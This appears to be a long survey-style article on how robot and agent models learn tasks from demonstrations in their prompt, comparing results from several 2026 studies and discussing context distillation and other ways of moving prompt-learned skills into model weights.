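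The fine-tuned model had about 50 times as many demonstrations, so its 24-point lead does not show that a demonstration helps more in training than in the prompt. It does show that one demonstration in the prompt was worth fewer than about 50 training demonstrations on these tasks.

The true number may be much lower. A single gradient step on one minute of recordings (about ten demonstrations) gave 66.5% on a held-out task. But Generalist AI does not report how well prompting worked on that task, and the task may have been easy.

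In some cases, prompting beat one to five gradient steps on the same demonstration data. This is the closest to an equal comparison, though the model may not have learned much from the data in so few steps. Ghosh and colleagues raised the same concern about language models fine-tuned too briefly. Generalist AI also gives no success rate for several demonstrations of one task in the prompt, although several of the shortest recordings would fit. It did combine recordings of two tasks, unzipping a pouch and taking money out of it, and the robot did one after the other, with a transition that was in neither recording.

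Skills learned from the prompt were more brittle than fine-tuned ones, but more fine-tuning made the model worse at improvising, presumably because it moved the model further from its broad pre-training. After fine-tuning on sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, for example, the model could improvise by sweeping with a banana, or by lifting the block with a dustpan and tipping it in.

### One video or 380 episodes

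Skild AI's *Introducing S1* describes S1, a model that can follow a video of a much longer task, such as potting a plant or making pancakes, for up to ten minutes. With one video, S1 completed 66% of the steps on tasks absent from its training. Skild AI compared it with a policy that receives its task in words, fine-tuned on between 1 and 2,000 recordings of a person steering the robot through a new task. That policy matched S1 after about 380 recordings and reached 86% with 2,000.

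Skild AI estimated the crossing at 380 by interpolation, drawing a line between two measured points, and did not test the policy there. Suppose a policy scored 55% after 100 recordings and 77% after 1,000. A score of 66% is halfway between them, which corresponds to 550 recordings on an ordinary scale but 316 on a logarithmic one, where each doubling takes up the same distance.

The estimate is also sensitive to errors in S1's score. If each doubling between 380 and 2,000 recordings raises success by the same amount, that amount is about eight points. A true score of 61% for S1 would then correspond to about 250 recordings, and a score of 71% to about 575, so the evidence supports no estimate more precise than "several hundred".

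| Policy with one demonstration in its prompt | Its score | Policy that got the training | Training demonstrations needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextFlow | 73.5% | $\pi_0$ | About 1 |
| GEN-1.5 | 59% | The same model | Fewer than 50 |
| S1 | 66% of steps | A language-prompted policy | About 380 |

Much of this spread probably comes from differences in how well the policies performed before fine-tuning. With only an instruction, $\pi_0$ already succeeded in 44.5% of the trials on ContextFlow's tasks, which resembled familiar ones. In a related experiment, Skild AI's language-prompted policy completed only 9% of the steps on new tasks. Many of the 380 recordings may have served to teach this policy what the task was, which a video can show at once. Skild AI never fine-tuned S1 itself, so nobody knows how many recordings S1 would have needed.

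A demonstration in the prompt can still save a lot of time. When staff wanted S1 to pot a plant, the robot made its first autonomous attempt 11 minutes after recording began. At five minutes each, 380 recordings would take almost 32 hours, not including training time.

### Why words did so badly

The 9% comes from an experiment in which Skild AI trained pairs of policies on the same data, with the same amount of computation and almost the same architecture. One policy in each pair received its tasks as videos and the other as words. The pre-training data ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 hours.

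On familiar tasks with 1,000 hours of training data, words worked better than video, by 53% to 43%. A video contains far more detail than a sentence, and Skild AI suggests that a policy with little training data can rely on the wrong details. With more data, video worked better, leading by 66% to 9% on unfamiliar tasks with 100,000 hours. This fits the earlier finding that varied training data make a model more likely to use the prompt.

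Skild AI also tested one familiar task under conditions increasingly unlike those in training, first moving the objects, then replacing them, and finally placing them so that the robot had to do half its actions with the other arm. In that last condition, the language-prompted policy's performance fell by up to three times as much as S1's. S1 can be given a new video recorded in the new layout, while the sentence describing the task stays the same. When Skild AI changed the scene without recording a new video, S1 coped with moved and replaced objects but did much worse when the task required the other arm.

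The policy that was instructed in words may have been given poor instructions. Skild AI does not say whether it got one instruction for the whole task or one for each step, which matters a great deal for an unfamiliar ten-minute job. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 60% to 80% on unseen tasks, or unseen combinations of task and robot, for a model from Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, that takes most of its instructions in words. For long tasks, a person coached the model one step at a time. With this coaching, it could load a sweet potato into an air fryer, although its robot data contained no examples of that task. The researchers then used the coaching sessions to train a second model to give the instructions, and the robot did about as well without the person.

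These tasks and scores are not comparable with Skild AI's, so they don't establish how much S1 gained from video. But they make 9% look like a low estimate of what can be achieved with words.

### Training on the specialists' work in advance

On familiar tasks, $\pi_{0.7}$ often succeeded more than 90% of the time without task-specific tuning. In making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, it matched separate models that the company had fine-tuned for each job by reinforcement learning. It also folded more laundry and built more boxes per hour than they did.

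One reason is that its training data included the specialists' own attempts, along with failures and clumsy demonstrations. Ai and colleagues labelled each recording with its speed, quality from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, so that the model could learn from a poor attempt without learning to copy it. When the robot works, its prompt specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. Versions trained without these labels, or without the recordings of earlier models at work, did significantly worse.

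So a user may not have to collect any extra demonstrations, but somebody collected the data earlier, and the broad model incorporates the results of task-specific training. Ai and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot always tell whether a task is new to the model, because their dataset is so large that it may include the relevant skills under another name.

### From steps to whole tasks

To pot a plant, a robot has to dig a hole, put the plant in and fill the hole with soil. If it drops the plant, it can't properly attempt the last step. Skild AI therefore had people restore the scene after failures so that graders could score every step. The 66% is an average over steps that began with this help available, whereas a robot working alone would have to recover by itself.

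If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and the steps are independent, the chance of completing all $n$ steps without help is

$$P = p^n$$

For ten steps at 66%, this is $0.66^{10}$, or about 1.6%. At the 86% that the language-prompted policy reached after 2,000 recordings, it is 22%. This 20-point improvement per step would make the robot finish the whole task 14 times as often.

The assumption that steps are independent is probably wrong here. Suppose the robot completes 95% of the steps on half its tasks and 37% on the other half. The average is still 66%, but the robot would finish about 60% of the easier tasks and almost none of the harder ones, or 30% overall. Errors can also build up. A plant that stands slightly crooked may count as a success for its own step but make the next one harder. A person who tidies up after a failure removes some of these problems.

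Skild AI shows videos of S1 completing tasks with dozens of movements. If a task had 30 steps and S1 had an independent 66% chance of succeeding at each, it would complete the task about four times in a million attempts. S1's success rate must therefore vary a lot between steps or tasks, unless the graded steps are much longer than single movements. The company does not report how often S1 finishes a whole task.

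### What more demonstrations buy

A robot that attempts 1,000 short jobs a day fails 410 times at a 59% success rate, 170 times at 83%, and 10 times at 99%. A factory might tolerate only the 99% rate.

In April 2026, Generalist reported that GEN-1, the predecessor of GEN-1.5, had an average success rate of 99% on three jobs: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. An older model, GEN-0, averaged 64% on the same jobs after fine-tuning, and a version without pre-training averaged 19%. GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data per job, but it also learned from its own attempts through reinforcement learning, so the demonstrations alone don't account for its success rate. Some other tasks the company tried did not reach 99%. Generalist's earlier *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* likewise attributes the highest success rates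 to extensive pre-training combined with plenty of task data.

A much smaller study shows more clearly how success grows with the number of demonstrations. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained several policies to use a cheap robot arm to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket while ignoring two red ones. ACT learned the task from scratch, whereas $\pi_{0.5}$, a predecessor of $\pi_{0.7}$, had extensive pre-training on robot data.

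| Training demonstrations | ACT: successes in 40 trials | Fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$: successes in 40 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 16 |
| 25 | 11 | 28 |
| 50 | 18 | 27 |
| 100 | 37 | 30 |
| 200 | 35 | 29 |

Pre-training gave $\pi_{0.5}$ a large advantage over ACT when demonstrations were scarce, but no measurable advantage with 100 or more. The recordings show that both models learned to reach the ball before they learned to grip it securely. With 12 demonstrations, ACT usually closed its gripper beside the ball. With 25 or 50, it mostly reached the ball but often lost it, and with 100 it delivered nearly every ball it picked up. From 25 demonstrations onwards, $\pi_{0.5}$ nearly always reached the ball, and its remaining failures were mostly in grasping.

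Cowling kept the number of training steps fixed for each policy, so adding demonstrations meant fewer passes over each one. $\pi_{0.5}$ trained on every moment of the recordings about 31 times with 12 demonstrations, but only about twice with 200. Its results might have kept improving with longer training, and ACT's lead at the end may not hold under other settings.

The study also shows that the exchange rate can vary greatly with the model and the training method. Interpolation on a logarithmic scale suggests that $\pi_{0.5}$ reaches 66% after about 23 demonstrations and ACT after about 68. A third version, in which Cowling trained only a small set of weights added to $\pi_{0.5}$ (0.07% of the total), would have made the rate look infinite. It succeeded in 4 of 110 trials, compared with 130 of 200 when a sixth of the weights were trained. Poor settings probably explain much of this failure,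 because in a small pilot, a learning rate ten times higher raised the third version's successes from 0 to 5 out of ten.

Flaws in the demonstrations can matter more than their number. Cowling's recordings typically began with almost three seconds of the operator staying still. Diffusion Policy learned from them to stay still too, and never started moving in 106 of 110 trials. After Cowling cut out the idle opening, it failed to start in 15 of 150. In Skild AI's example of a prompted robot ignoring a flaw, the person in the video dropped an egg too early and made a mess, but S1 did the same step with a controlled movement. This is one chosen example, so it does not show how often S1 copies mistakes.

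### How much company tests can show

Neither Generalist AI nor Skild AI says how many trials its prompting results are based on. When Cowling tested the same trained policy twice, with ten trials each time, the two scores differed by two successes on average. Even with 40 trials for each policy, differences of less than about 25 percentage points could be due to chance. By that standard, chance could explain language's ten-point lead on familiar tasks but not the gap between 66% and 9%. Generalist AI gives a standard deviation of about ten points for both of its averages. If this is the spread across the ten tasks, each average is uncertain by roughly three points, and the gap between 59% and 83% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

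Each company also chose the tasks, the baseline and the scoring, a problem that more trials would not fix. The most useful evidence comes from comparisons within one company, especially the Skild AI experiment in which the two policies shared their training data. Ranking GEN-1.5 against S1 would be a mistake, because one score counts whole short tasks and the other counts steps within long ones.

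Outsiders also cannot check how new the tasks were. Skild AI quotes the robotics researcher Jim Fan, who points out that success at in-context learning depends on how far the test is from the training data. Deepak Pathak, the company's chief executive, told Wessling (2026, *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*) that after S1 flipped a pancake, staff searched millions of hours of training data for any kind of flipping and found none. This is good evidence that flipping was new to S1, if the search would have caught flipping described in other words, but the 66% is an average over many movements.

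Two researchers outside the companies were impressed, though neither added an independent measurement. Li (2026) reports in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* that Ted Xiao, who formerly worked on Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, called learning a new task from one demonstration a "holy grail" of robotics and GEN-1.5 the best result so far. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, considers it settled that in-context learning can scale to general robot manipulation, citing GEN-1.5, S1 and work by two other groups.

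Paxton also writes that developers often have to train robot models specifically to use a video prompt. Generalist AI did not train GEN-1.5 to do this, and suggests that the model may have learned to continue patterns because ordinary physical work is repetitive. The company describes its prompting as "closer to reminding the model of something it nearly knows".

Pathak told Wessling that S1 was not quite ready for people's homes. A month after Skild AI introduced S1, its *Physical Self-Play* (2026) presented further training by reinforcement learning as the next stage. The company had robots learn football in simulation by playing against recent versions of themselves, because it believes a model that has learned only from human data cannot exceed human ability.

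## Why do agents that learn rules on a screen fail to apply them with a robot?

S1 and GEN-1.5 come from companies that trained them on robot data. A general-purpose model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can also control a robot if a harness sends it camera images, carries out the movements it outputs and then sends new images. The same model can use ordinary software by clicking and typing, so researchers can teach it the same kind of rule in both settings and compare the results.

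### The same kind of rule in two worlds

*ICLWorld*, the benchmark whose rules appear only in the context, has 160 tasks, of which 110 take place in web applications or on a computer desktop and 50 at a table with a simulated two-armed robot. Each task has a goal and a rule about how to reach it, and the rule has three versions. In one robot task, the goal is to load four blocks into a box. Version A requires the order red, yellow, blue, green, and version C requires the reverse. All versions start from the same scene, so an agent that acts out of habit can satisfy at most one.

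The agent learns the rule from a written description or from a video that demonstrates the rule without stating it. For the robot tasks, the video shows a person's hands at a real table. The researchers built every environment and recorded all 630 videos themselves, so the models could not have been trained on them.

The agent sees a browser page in both computer and robot tasks. In a computer task, the page is the application itself. In a robot task, it is a control panel with three camera views and buttons that move, turn, open or close each gripper. The agent chooses a few button presses with distances or angles, and the simulation then pauses until the agent has looked at the result. The agent never receives the objects' coordinates.

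To check that the tasks require the rule, the researchers gave three models the goal but not the rule on 54 tasks. The models succeeded on 3% to 8% of the computer tasks and none of the robot tasks. The few successes were lucky guesses. For example, one model merging conflicting records kept the newer values, which happened to be what the rule required.

| Model | Computer, written rule | Computer, video | Robot, written rule | Robot, video |
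|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.8% | 81.8% | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.5% | 77.3% | 24.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 33.6% | 29.1% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.6% | 14.5% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35.5% | 28.2% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 28.2% | 24.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Across the two forms of teaching, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on an average of 82% of computer runs and 27% of robot runs, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 76% and 26%. No model succeeded on more than 8.3% of the hardest robot tasks, which need fine movements or many steps.

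These figures all come from version C of the rules, which was by far the easiest for GPT-6 Astra on a computer. The researchers ran 37 computer tasks with every version. When taught by video, the model succeeded on 75.7% of them with version C and 48.6% with each of the other two. Its average over the three versions was 57.7%, compared with 19.6% on the 17 robot tasks. That gap is still large, but smaller than the main results suggest.

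GPT-6 Astra succeeded under all three versions on 37.8% of the computer tasks. If its successes had been independent across versions, the figure would have been about 18%, so the model tended to succeed or fail on the same tasks whichever rule it received.

### Where the robot runs go wrong

Before each run, the researchers asked a separate copy of the agent a multiple-choice question about the rule, so that its answer could not influence the run. After watching the videos, GPT-6 Astra answered 50 of 51 robot questions correctly (98%) but completed only 10 of the 51 runs (20%). On the computer tasks, it answered 97% correctly and completed 58%.

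The questions may overstate how well the models understood the rules, because recognising the right option is easier than working out a rule unaided. GLM-5.3-Flash answered every robot question correctly but completed 6% of the runs, so the questions were probably too easy to distinguish good from partial understanding.

The results with written rules are better evidence. An agent that reads "green, blue, yellow, red" doesn't have to infer the rule, yet the two best models did no better on robot tasks with written rules than with videos. About 85% of their failed robot runs earned no partial credit, whereas an agent that could handle the objects but misremembered part of the rule would usually get some steps right.

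In one run of the block-loading task, GPT-6 Astra answered the question correctly and picked up the right block first. It lowered the block into the box, but the block did not settle into its cell. The agent tried several times to grasp it again, then gave up. GPT-6 Astra gave up in 76% of its failed robot runs. Claude Opus 5.5 instead declared an unfinished task complete in 56% of its failures, so misreading the camera images is also part of the problem.

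Although both tasks use the same interface, the models have probably had much more practice with software than with robots, because clicking is the normal way to use software and few people steer a robot by pressing buttons on a web page. The researchers also did not test the same robot movements under an ordinary rule, such as letting the agent load the blocks in any order. The agent might have failed just as often, which would suggest that the difficulty had little to do with learning from context. The researchers did not fine-tune a model on the demonstrations either, so the results don't show whether training would have worked better.

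### Copying the video or applying its rule

An agent can succeed in the demonstrated situation by repeating what it saw. *ICLWorld* therefore includes tests with new items in the same environment and tests in a different environment. Computer tasks move to an application with the same functions but a different layout, and robot tasks move to a setup with a different arm, a different table and different friction.

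On 13 easy computer tasks, the four weaker models succeeded 84.6% of the time when the test repeated the situation in the video and 46.2% of the time with new items. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra went from 100% to 88.5%. Success with written rules hardly changed, so the new items were not harder in themselves. The weaker models had apparently copied many of the actions without learning the rule behind them.

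The two leading models also did as well when the task moved to an unfamiliar application, averaging 77% with video in both cases. The robot results are too sparse to tell whether the same is true there. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 4 of 15 tasks with new items and 2 of 17 with a different arm and table. In every robot run, the model also had to transfer a rule from human hands to a simulated robot, but this seems to have made little difference. When the researchers replaced the real videos with simulated ones, GPT-6 Astra completed 4 of 17 tasks instead of 3.

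Written rules had the largest advantage over video, about ten points, when the rule was a procedure. They also helped when the agent had to work out how to label or select items. A video can show which cards someone picked, but the viewer has to guess why.

### What three trials on a real robot can show

*In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested demonstrations on physical robots. Its harness, GPT-Policy, gives GPT-6 Astra selected frames from a video, and the model responds with target positions for the gripper. Software calculates the joint movements and reports what happened. For some tasks, the model also received the positions and commands recorded while a person steered the robot through the demonstration.

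| Task | No demonstration | Video | Video and recorded actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a red towel | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Not tested |
| Pick up a notebook | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Not tested |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Remove and reinsert a plug | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The first two videos show a person and the other two show a robot. For the plug, the paper gives 2 of 3 in its table of results but 0 of 3 in its text. The table is probably right, because the text also says recorded actions gave the highest success on both robot-video tasks.

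Fisher's exact test shows how little a single row establishes. Suppose the towel video made no difference, so that the two successes fell at random among the six trials. There are 15 ways to choose two trials out of six, and in 3 of them both belong to the video group:

$$P = \frac{\binom{3}{2}\binom{3}{0}}{\binom{6}{2}} = \frac{3}{15} = 0.2$$

The opposite result, with both successes in the group without a video, is just as likely. So the two-sided value is $p = 0.4$, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large 40% of the time. Even a result of 3 of 3 against 0 of 3 would give $p = 0.1$.

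The four tasks together give stronger evidence. With video alone, the robot succeeded in 6 of 12 trials, compared with 0 of 12 without a demonstration, and the same test gives $p \approx 0.01$. Combining the trials treats four different tasks as one, but the result makes it unlikely that the videos had no effect. The evidence for recorded actions is weaker, since it depends on one extra success with the bottle and two with the plug.

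### Why one demonstration helped in one study and not in another

A much larger experiment in simulation found no overall benefit from showing the model a demonstration. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra choose every movement of a two-armed robot in RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 tasks. They tested 340 pairings of task and layout, each with and without one demonstration from a different layout of the same task.

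| What GPT-6 Astra received | Successes in 340 trials |
|---|---|
| No demonstration | 78 (22.9%) |
| Images and gripper positions | 61 (17.9%) |
| A description of the same movements in words | 44 (12.9%) |

When the demonstration used images and positions, 31 failures became successes and 48 successes became failures. In a paired test, a difference this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so this demonstration may have done no harm. With the written version, 18 failures became successes and 52 successes became failures, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. On the 15 tasks the model had never solved without help, it succeeded in 2 of 150 trials with the images and in none with the written version.

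*RoboICL* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used the same model on the same benchmark and reported large gains. Across ten tasks with five layouts each, one demonstration raised the average progress score from 45.6 to 60.6. Progress scores give credit for partly finished tasks, so they are not directly comparable with the success rates above.

Almost all of the gain came from two tasks. The score for building a tower rose from 16 to 100, and the score for folding clothes rose from 4 to 84. One of the other eight tasks had no demonstration. On the remaining seven, scores fell by two points on average, including a drop from 100 to 71 for sorting objects. A demonstration helped on some tasks and hurt on others in both studies, so the two studies agree more than their headline results suggest. The average depends a good deal on which tasks the researchers chose.

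The controllers also differ. Liu and colleagues emphasise that their system scored 20 to 27 points higher than Zhang and colleagues' system in every category they compared. One category consisted of open-ended tasks for which no demonstrations were available. The gain there was still 20 points, so much of the improvement must have come from the harness.

One likely reason is that the model has too few chances to correct itself. In the harness of Zhang and colleagues, a single request could move the arms for up to ten seconds, whereas Liu and colleagues limited each request to between 0.2 and 1 second of movement. Liu and colleagues also kept images from earlier stages of the attempt. Zhang and colleagues kept all the text but only the images from the last two turns.

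A demonstration can leave less room in the context for these records of the current attempt. In a test on four tasks, Liu and colleagues divided 24 slots in the context between excerpts from the demonstration and moments from the robot's own run. An even split scored 80.25. With 22 slots for the demonstration and 2 for the run, the score fell to 60.75. Nobody has swapped the demonstrations between the two harnesses, so we don't know how much of the conflict this loss of room explains. Zhang and colleagues suggest two other possible causes. The model may have copied positions that suited only the demonstrated layout, or it may already have understood the task and lacked precision.

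### Learning from the current attempt

A robot can learn things from its own attempts that a demonstration leaves out. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Physical Experience*, tested this with GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot, using 12 tasks with three trials each. When the model saw only the current images and state, it succeeded in 2 of 36 trials. When its context also contained its earlier observations, actions and results, it succeeded in 19. In picking up keys and cable ties, it went from succeeding in none of the six trials to succeeding in all six.

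The model's weights could evidently produce these grasps, but without a record of the last attempt, the model could not tell whether it had closed the gripper too high or too far to the left. With a record, Claude Opus 5.5 went from 0 of 9 to 4 of 9 on the three tasks of picking up small objects, but OpenAI's Sol 5.6 went from 1 of 9 to 0 of 9.

The full harness, LEXP, adds a planner and keeps written lessons between trials. It succeeded in 23 of 36 trials, and the four extra successes could easily be chance. They came mostly from long tasks, and results on fine manipulation stayed the same. In one task, the robot had to move bread with tongs. In the first trial, it took 333 seconds to learn to change its view so that it could see the tips of the tongs. In the next two trials, it moved a camera to inspect them after 88 and 83 seconds.

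More time to correct mistakes has an even larger effect in simulation. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), the model studied RoboDojo's training demonstrations before the test and wrote its own notes and helper programs. Its success rate rose from 15.6% to 29.7% with the usual step limit, and to 81.9% with up to ten times as many steps. The model often needs many tries to get the movements right, so its low scores under the usual limit do not mean that it is incapable of them.

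In *ICLWorld*, every failed robot run by GPT-6 Astra ended before the step limit because the agent gave up or declared the task complete. A harness that made the agent check the result and keep trying might have raised its score.

This remedy is harder to use on real robots. The simulation pauses while the model computes its next action, and a RoboDojo episode with the larger limit took more than three hours on average. In physical trials, motors overheated, hard contact triggered safety stops, and the robot could not always retrieve objects it had dropped. Zhang and colleagues stopped their own hardware tests after the model's movements damaged equipment.

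### Procedure, movement and contact

Demonstrations helped most with the procedure, that is, which object to take, what to do with it and in what order. They could also change the robot's strategy. When Zeng and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra a flawless demonstration of folding a towel, it grasped the near corners, failed, tried again and gave up. After a demonstration that included recovering from a mistake, it checked that it was holding the edge and pulled the towel closer. But the robot never folded the towel in their main trials.

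Recorded actions also supplied some of the movement. For the bottle cap, the model received 205 recorded samples of positions and commands along with 13 video frames. In the runs that Cheng and colleagues examined, the robot then held its grippers at angles closer to those in the demonstration. But a movement recorded with one object may not suit another. After three demonstrations, Liu and colleagues' robot arm scored a perfect 100 when folding a familiar towel. It scored 40 on a larger towel because it followed the demonstrated motion too closely.

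The prompt did not reliably provide control during contact. With three demonstrations, the same arm picked up a peg in all five trials but pushed it into a hole with a one-millimetre tolerance in only two. In the other three, it stalled at the hole, where successive camera images looked almost the same. In the physical trials of *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, which used no demonstrations, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to move rigid objects and 0 of 11 attempts to insert a plug. Cheng and colleagues' table lists 2 successes in 3 attempts at plug insertion with recorded actions. If that figure is right, recorded actions can sometimes help with this task, though the plugs and robots were different.

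Training on robot data appears to supply more of this control. Without demonstrations, GPT-6 Astra averaged 4% on RoboDojo's precision tasks, compared with 20% for the best of 40 policies trained for robots. The best policy reached 59% on inserting tubes, where GPT-6 Astra scored 0%. But GPT-6 Astra outperformed the trained policies on open-ended tasks, such as solving an equation with blocks, averaging 31% when none of them exceeded 5%.

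The two also work better together than alone. A version of $\pi_{0.5}$ fine-tuned on RoboDojo succeeded 6.9% of the time by itself, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded 29.7% of the time with its notes and programs. When $\pi_{0.5}$ proposed the movements and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them using those notes, success rose to 54.2%, but this used about twice as many tokens. The instructions for what to do and how to begin came from the prompt, while the fine control came from trained weights or from repeated correction during the run.

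## Can what is learned in the prompt be moved into the weights, and does it need to be?

A developer pays for a prompt every time a model uses it. When an agent starts every job with the same long instructions and examples, it can be cheaper to pay once to train the model to behave the same way without them.

### When training pays for itself

Consider an illustrative agent with a standing prompt of 20,000 tokens. Its provider caches the prompt, which means keeping the keys and values that the model computed for it, and charges $0.30 per million tokens to reuse them. For each call, the prompt costs

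$$20{,}000 \times \frac{\$0.30}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$0.006$$

A training run that costs $600 and makes the prompt unnecessary therefore pays for itself after 100,000 calls.

At 10,000 calls a day, that takes ten days. At 400 calls a day it takes 250 days, and by then the developer may have changed the task or moved to a newer base model. Either change usually requires retraining, whereas a text prompt often needs only some editing. If the developer retrains every 180 days, training is cheaper only if the agent makes more than about 556 calls a day.

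The result depends on the prices. If the cache has expired and the same tokens cost ten times as much, training pays for itself after 10,000 calls. But the $600 doesn't include collecting data and testing the new model, and a custom model may also cost more to run.

### Training a model to act as if it had read the prompt

Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it behaved with that prompt. The same model plays two roles.

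1. As the teacher, the model receives a question $x$ together with the prompt $c$. Software records the probability it gives to every possible next token.
2. As the student, it receives only the question.
3. The loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.
4. A gradient step changes the student's weights to reduce this difference.
5. After many questions, the developer removes the prompt.

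A common choice of loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, summed over the tokens of the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \sum_v \pi(v \mid x, c, y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi(v \mid x, c, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $v$ runs over all possible tokens and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. Suppose that with the recording in its prompt, the packing robot gives a 90% probability to starting with the plates and 10% to starting with the bushings. Without the recording, it gives them 20% and 80%. The loss for that choice is $0.9 \log_2(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 \log_2(0.1/0.8)$, or about 1.65 bits. It reaches zero when the robot gives the same probabilities without the recording as with it.

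The student learns the prompt's effect only on the questions it is trained on. If the prompt contains a rule about refunds and no training question involves refunds, the student may never learn the rule.

The teacher can also have information that the agent would not have when doing the task. The RSD system gave its teacher hindsight and notes from other games, and this training helped far more than putting the notes in the prompt.

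### Letting the student write the answers

Earlier versions of context distillation usually trained the student on answers the teacher had written, so the student got no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) had the student write the answers instead. The teacher, which could see an expert's answer to the same question, then gave its own probabilities for each token. Training a model on its own output is called on-policy training.

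On a test of calling software tools, their model of 7 billion weights solved 42% of the problems alone and 100% as the teacher. The perfect score is unsurprising, since the expert's answer was in the prompt. The teacher's reasoning was also valid in all 50 cases that the researchers inspected, which is better evidence that it was not just copying. Its outputs also stayed closer to the original model's than those of a model fine-tuned on the same demonstrations (a KL divergence of 0.68 nats compared with 1.26).

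The researchers also tested whether a model could absorb new facts, using about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025. The original model could not answer any of the questions about them.

| Method | Fully correct answers | Correct answers to indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| The right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |
| Training on the text of the articles | 9% | 7% |
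| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |

Self-distillation nearly removed the disadvantage that fine-tuning usually has on indirect questions, which use a fact in a new way. Such a question might ask which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, without naming a disaster. The model with the article in its prompt still did slightly better and needed no training, but the researchers always gave it the right article, which a real search would sometimes fail to find.

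The method depends on in-context learning, because a model that learns little from the demonstration makes a poor teacher. On science questions, self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a model of 3 billion weights, but beat it by 4 points with 7 billion and by 7 points with 14 billion.

Self-distillation can also preserve a model's habits when the demonstrations lack them. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a reasoning model on medical answers that did not include any reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning shortened the model's responses and cut its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, while self-distillation raised its accuracy to 43.7%. But they had difficulty using self-distillation to teach a model to reason at length if it did not already do so.

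Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. The student sometimes began its answers with phrases such as "Based on the text...", although it had been given no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this.

### Training material that the model writes for itself

Another approach has the model turn a document into better training material. MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* (2025) compares a model trained this way to a student who writes notes and then studies them. In SEAL, a method by Zweiger and colleagues (2025), the model first reads a passage and writes several sets of training text. SEAL then fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each set and tests that copy on questions about the passage without showing it the text. A set earns a reward of 1 if its copy improved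 and 0 otherwise, and the model is then trained to write more text like the sets that earned a 1.

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi et al., 2026) reports results for SEAL on questions about Wikipedia passages. The original model answered 31.9% of the questions correctly without seeing a passage. Fine-tuning on a single passage raised this only to 33.4%, while SEAL raised it to 46.7%. With 200 passages at once, SEAL scored 43.2%. The earlier experiments with added inferences also showed that facts are easier to learn from text that spells out what follows from them. SEAL's contribution is to learn which text to write, but this takes a lot of compute because it has to fine-tune a copy of the model for every attempt.

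A hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network, could avoid these repeated training runs by reading a document and producing a weight change in one pass. Developers could train it on many documents with the distillation loss above, so that a model with the weight change behaves like a model with the document in its context. This is difficult because the hypernetwork has to find a single change that works reasonably well for every later question. In the formula of Dherin and colleagues, a weight change can reproduce the effect of a context exactly for one query token, but the next token needs a different change.

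### Agent skills in small modules

An agent that repeats one kind of job also rereads its instructions and the record of its earlier steps before every action. In *From History to State*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) moved the procedure into added weights and shortened the record, a method they call constant-context skill learning.

1. An ordinary program, the tracker, follows the agent's progress. In a household game, it lists the target object, what the agent is holding, the places it has checked and the current subgoal.
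2. The model receives the goal, the latest observation, the previous step and this list. Imitation training teaches it to produce the expert's next action.
3. Reinforcement learning then has the model try each training task four times. The tracker's rules reward progress on subgoals and penalise invalid or repeated actions.

Training leaves the original weights frozen and changes only a small module for each kind of job, which has about 2% as many weights as the model. The results below are for Qwen3-8B on new tasks of familiar kinds. The last two columns compare the trained agent with one that kept its full history in the prompt.

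| Test | No training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Tokens per attempt, full history | Tokens per attempt, trained module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld: household games | 0.0% | 61.7% | 89.6% | 34,145 | 2,851 |
| WebShop: online shopping | 22.5% | 62.2% | 76.8% | 46,531 | 3,353 |
| SciWorld: science experiments | 4.9% | 52.0% | 66.4% | 39,550 | 16,182 |

Imitation added between 40 and 62 points, and reinforcement learning added another 14 to 28. On SciWorld, the researchers used reinforcement learning for only four of the nine task types, because the other five were nearly mastered after imitation.

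The untrained model's scores understate what a prompt can do, because it received the short input designed for the trained model. With its full history in the prompt, the same model scored 46.3% on the household games. With Zep's skill files, it scored 82.8% in a different harness after 204 practice games. The module reached 89.6% after 2,628 expert demonstrations and about 4,000 practice attempts. Training may have produced the better agent, but it used far more experience.

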